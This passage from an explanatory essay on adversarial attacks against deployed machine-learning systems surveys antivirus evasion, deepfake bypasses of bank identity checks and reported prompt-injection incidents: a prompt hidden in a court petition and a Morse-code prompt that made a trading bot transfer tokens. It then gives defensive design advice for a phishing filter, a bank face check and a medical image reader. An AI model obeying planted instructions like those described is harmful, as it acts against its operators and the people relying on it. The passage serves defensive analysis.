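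Researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus program Cylance and found the list it used to avoid blocking legitimate software. When they copied text associated with that list into malicious files, Cylance accepted the files. Criminals could have done the same. Raff and colleagues think a robust model was one of the few real remedies, because anyone could buy the program and study it at home.

Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of their own malware detectors, assuming that it ran in the cloud and returned only labels. They trained a substitute model on those labels and used it to evade the detector. Like the Proofpoint attack, this one depended on unrestricted access to the model's answers. Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to ordinary security measures, such as monitoring and limiting access, that could stop attackers at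 this stage.

Incident records from 2026 contain many attacks on AI systems, but few that resemble the ones in research papers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists by title the 148 records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July. None of the first 122 titles describes an adversarial example that someone optimised against a model. The closest cases involved instructions to language models. Someone reportedly hid a prompt in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate a system called Galileu, and an X user reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. In March, the security research group Unit 42 reported its first case of a web page evading an AI system that reviews advertisements.

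Criminals have also continued to fool face checks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes AI-written summaries of news about such incidents, so the details need some caution. OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026) describes a group that used face-spoofing software to get into bank accounts and trade them. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Aadhaar Security in Ahmedabad Loan Fraud* (2026) reports that four men in India used deepfake videos to get past the national identity system, changed the phone number linked to a businessman's identity, opened a bank account and took out a loan. OECD's *AI Deepfake Tools Bypass KYC, Fueling Financial Fraud in Crypto and Banking* (2026) reports that a darknet seller offers software that changes a person's face and voice during a live identity check.

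A deepfake of this kind imitates a person's face and needn't exploit a flaw in a particular model. The criminal can make it without the model's weights, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection.

The lack of optimised attacks in these records is only weak evidence that they don't happen. Atherton warns that the records partly reflect what the database's editors chose to research. An optimised spam message that gets past a filter also looks like any other miss, and perhaps nobody investigates how the sender wrote it. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

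Attackers may also change their methods. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Optimisation was rarely the easiest method when a label-only attack took 100,000 queries, but it could be now that some take 20. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve only their standard security.

### Four questions to ask before deployment

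These cases suggest that an operator should ask who supplies the input, whether attackers can reuse one successful attack against everyone, whether anyone would notice a failure, and how much harm a mistake would do.

The first question helps to show whether anyone has both the opportunity and a reason to attack. The other three affect how much an attack is worth, which is roughly

gain per use × uses per day × days until the operator stops it.

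Suppose a way past a spam filter earns $2 per use and works 5,000 times a day, for $10,000 a day. If the filter's weights are in silicon, the spammer might have to spend more than $50,000 to extract them, by Li's estimate. The spammer would recover $50,000 in five days, and might then profit for years. If the operator could stop the attack after three days, the spammer would earn only $30,000 and lose money. Repairing a model quickly can therefore protect it better than making its weights expensive to extract, provided the operator notices the attack and the repair works.

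The table applies the questions to three products.

| | Phishing filter in a browser | Face check at a bank | Offline medical image reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input? | The attacker | The customer, or a criminal posing as one | Usually hospital staff |
| Can attackers replay a success? | Yes, on every browser with the same version | They can reuse the method on many accounts | Rarely, since each scan is different |
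| Would anyone notice a failure? | Often only after people have lost passwords | Usually, but perhaps after the money has gone | Perhaps not for months |
| How costly is a mistake? | Stolen passwords, or a warning on an honest site | A fraudulent loan, or an honest customer turned away | A missed disease, or needless treatment |

### A browser's phishing filter

An on-device filter with a server check suits a browser, because the browser loads pages that phishers hide from the operator's servers. But the operator should assume that phishers can study the filter, and that hiding its weights would hardly slow them down.

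This arrangement's main weakness is that the server checks only what the filter flags. The browser could also send the server a random sample of unflagged pages, so that phishers could never be sure of avoiding the server's check. If browsers sent 1% of these visits, a page with 100 visitors would have a 63% chance of reaching the server, and one with 300 visitors a 95% chance. The server would have to judge the page as the browser saw it, because the site might show the server a harmless version. Users would lose some privacy, since the browser would report some of the legitimate pages they visit.

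The browser could also take a second screenshot when the user starts typing a password, which would help against logos that load slowly. A more robust model might help too, since phishers can get white-box access to the filter. But nearly all pages people visit are harmless, so even a small increase in false alarms could outweigh the benefit.

### A face check at a bank

A bank should make the final decision on its server, where it can limit attempts, delay a payment and replace the model quickly. Keeping the weights secret matters less, because criminals have succeeded with fake video. Training the model to resist small pixel changes might not help either, since a deepfake can change the whole face.

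The bank mainly needs evidence that the video came from a real camera. Protected hardware in the phone could provide some by signing what the camera records, but a criminal could still point the camera at a screen. The bank therefore shouldn't release money based on a face check alone.

Raff and colleagues suggest that people register in person and receive a cryptographic key that they can use later to prove their identity. One-time passwords are a weaker safeguard, since the Ahmedabad group reportedly got past both those and the face check. In-person registration is a burden for honest customers who live far from a branch, and people can lose a key. The bank could require these steps only for large loans and for changes to a customer's phone number.

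If many banks buy the same face check, an attack that fools it at one bank may work at all of them. The banks would benefit from sharing reports of new attacks quickly, even if each runs the model on its own server.

### A medical image reader that works offline

Outsiders can rarely supply the scans that a hospital's model reads. Raff and colleagues point out that someone with enough access to alter a scan undetected could more easily change the patient's medical record. Criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which pays better.

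Ordinary mistakes, such as those the model can make after the hospital buys a new scanner, are a greater danger. An offline device can't alert its maker to them, so the hospital should have doctors reread a random sample of scans and report the errors. The maker also needs a way to deliver signed updates, such as a storage drive that a technician brings, and regulators' permission for them. Wiring the weights into a chip would be a poor choice, because it would make even ordinary mistakes hard to correct.

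Secrecy adds little safety here, so open weights could be reasonable if the maker can still earn enough from the product. The hospital could test the model on its own patients' scans without sending them to anyone, and outside researchers could look for groups of patients for whom it works poorly.

Open weights would be riskier if the people who supply the scans profited from the result. Suppose an insurer pays a clinic for each disease the model finds. A dishonest clinic with the weights could alter healthy patients' scans until the model reported a disease. The insurer could run a second, private model on its own server, but the altered scans might fool that one too, so the insurer would also need to have independent doctors rescan some patients.
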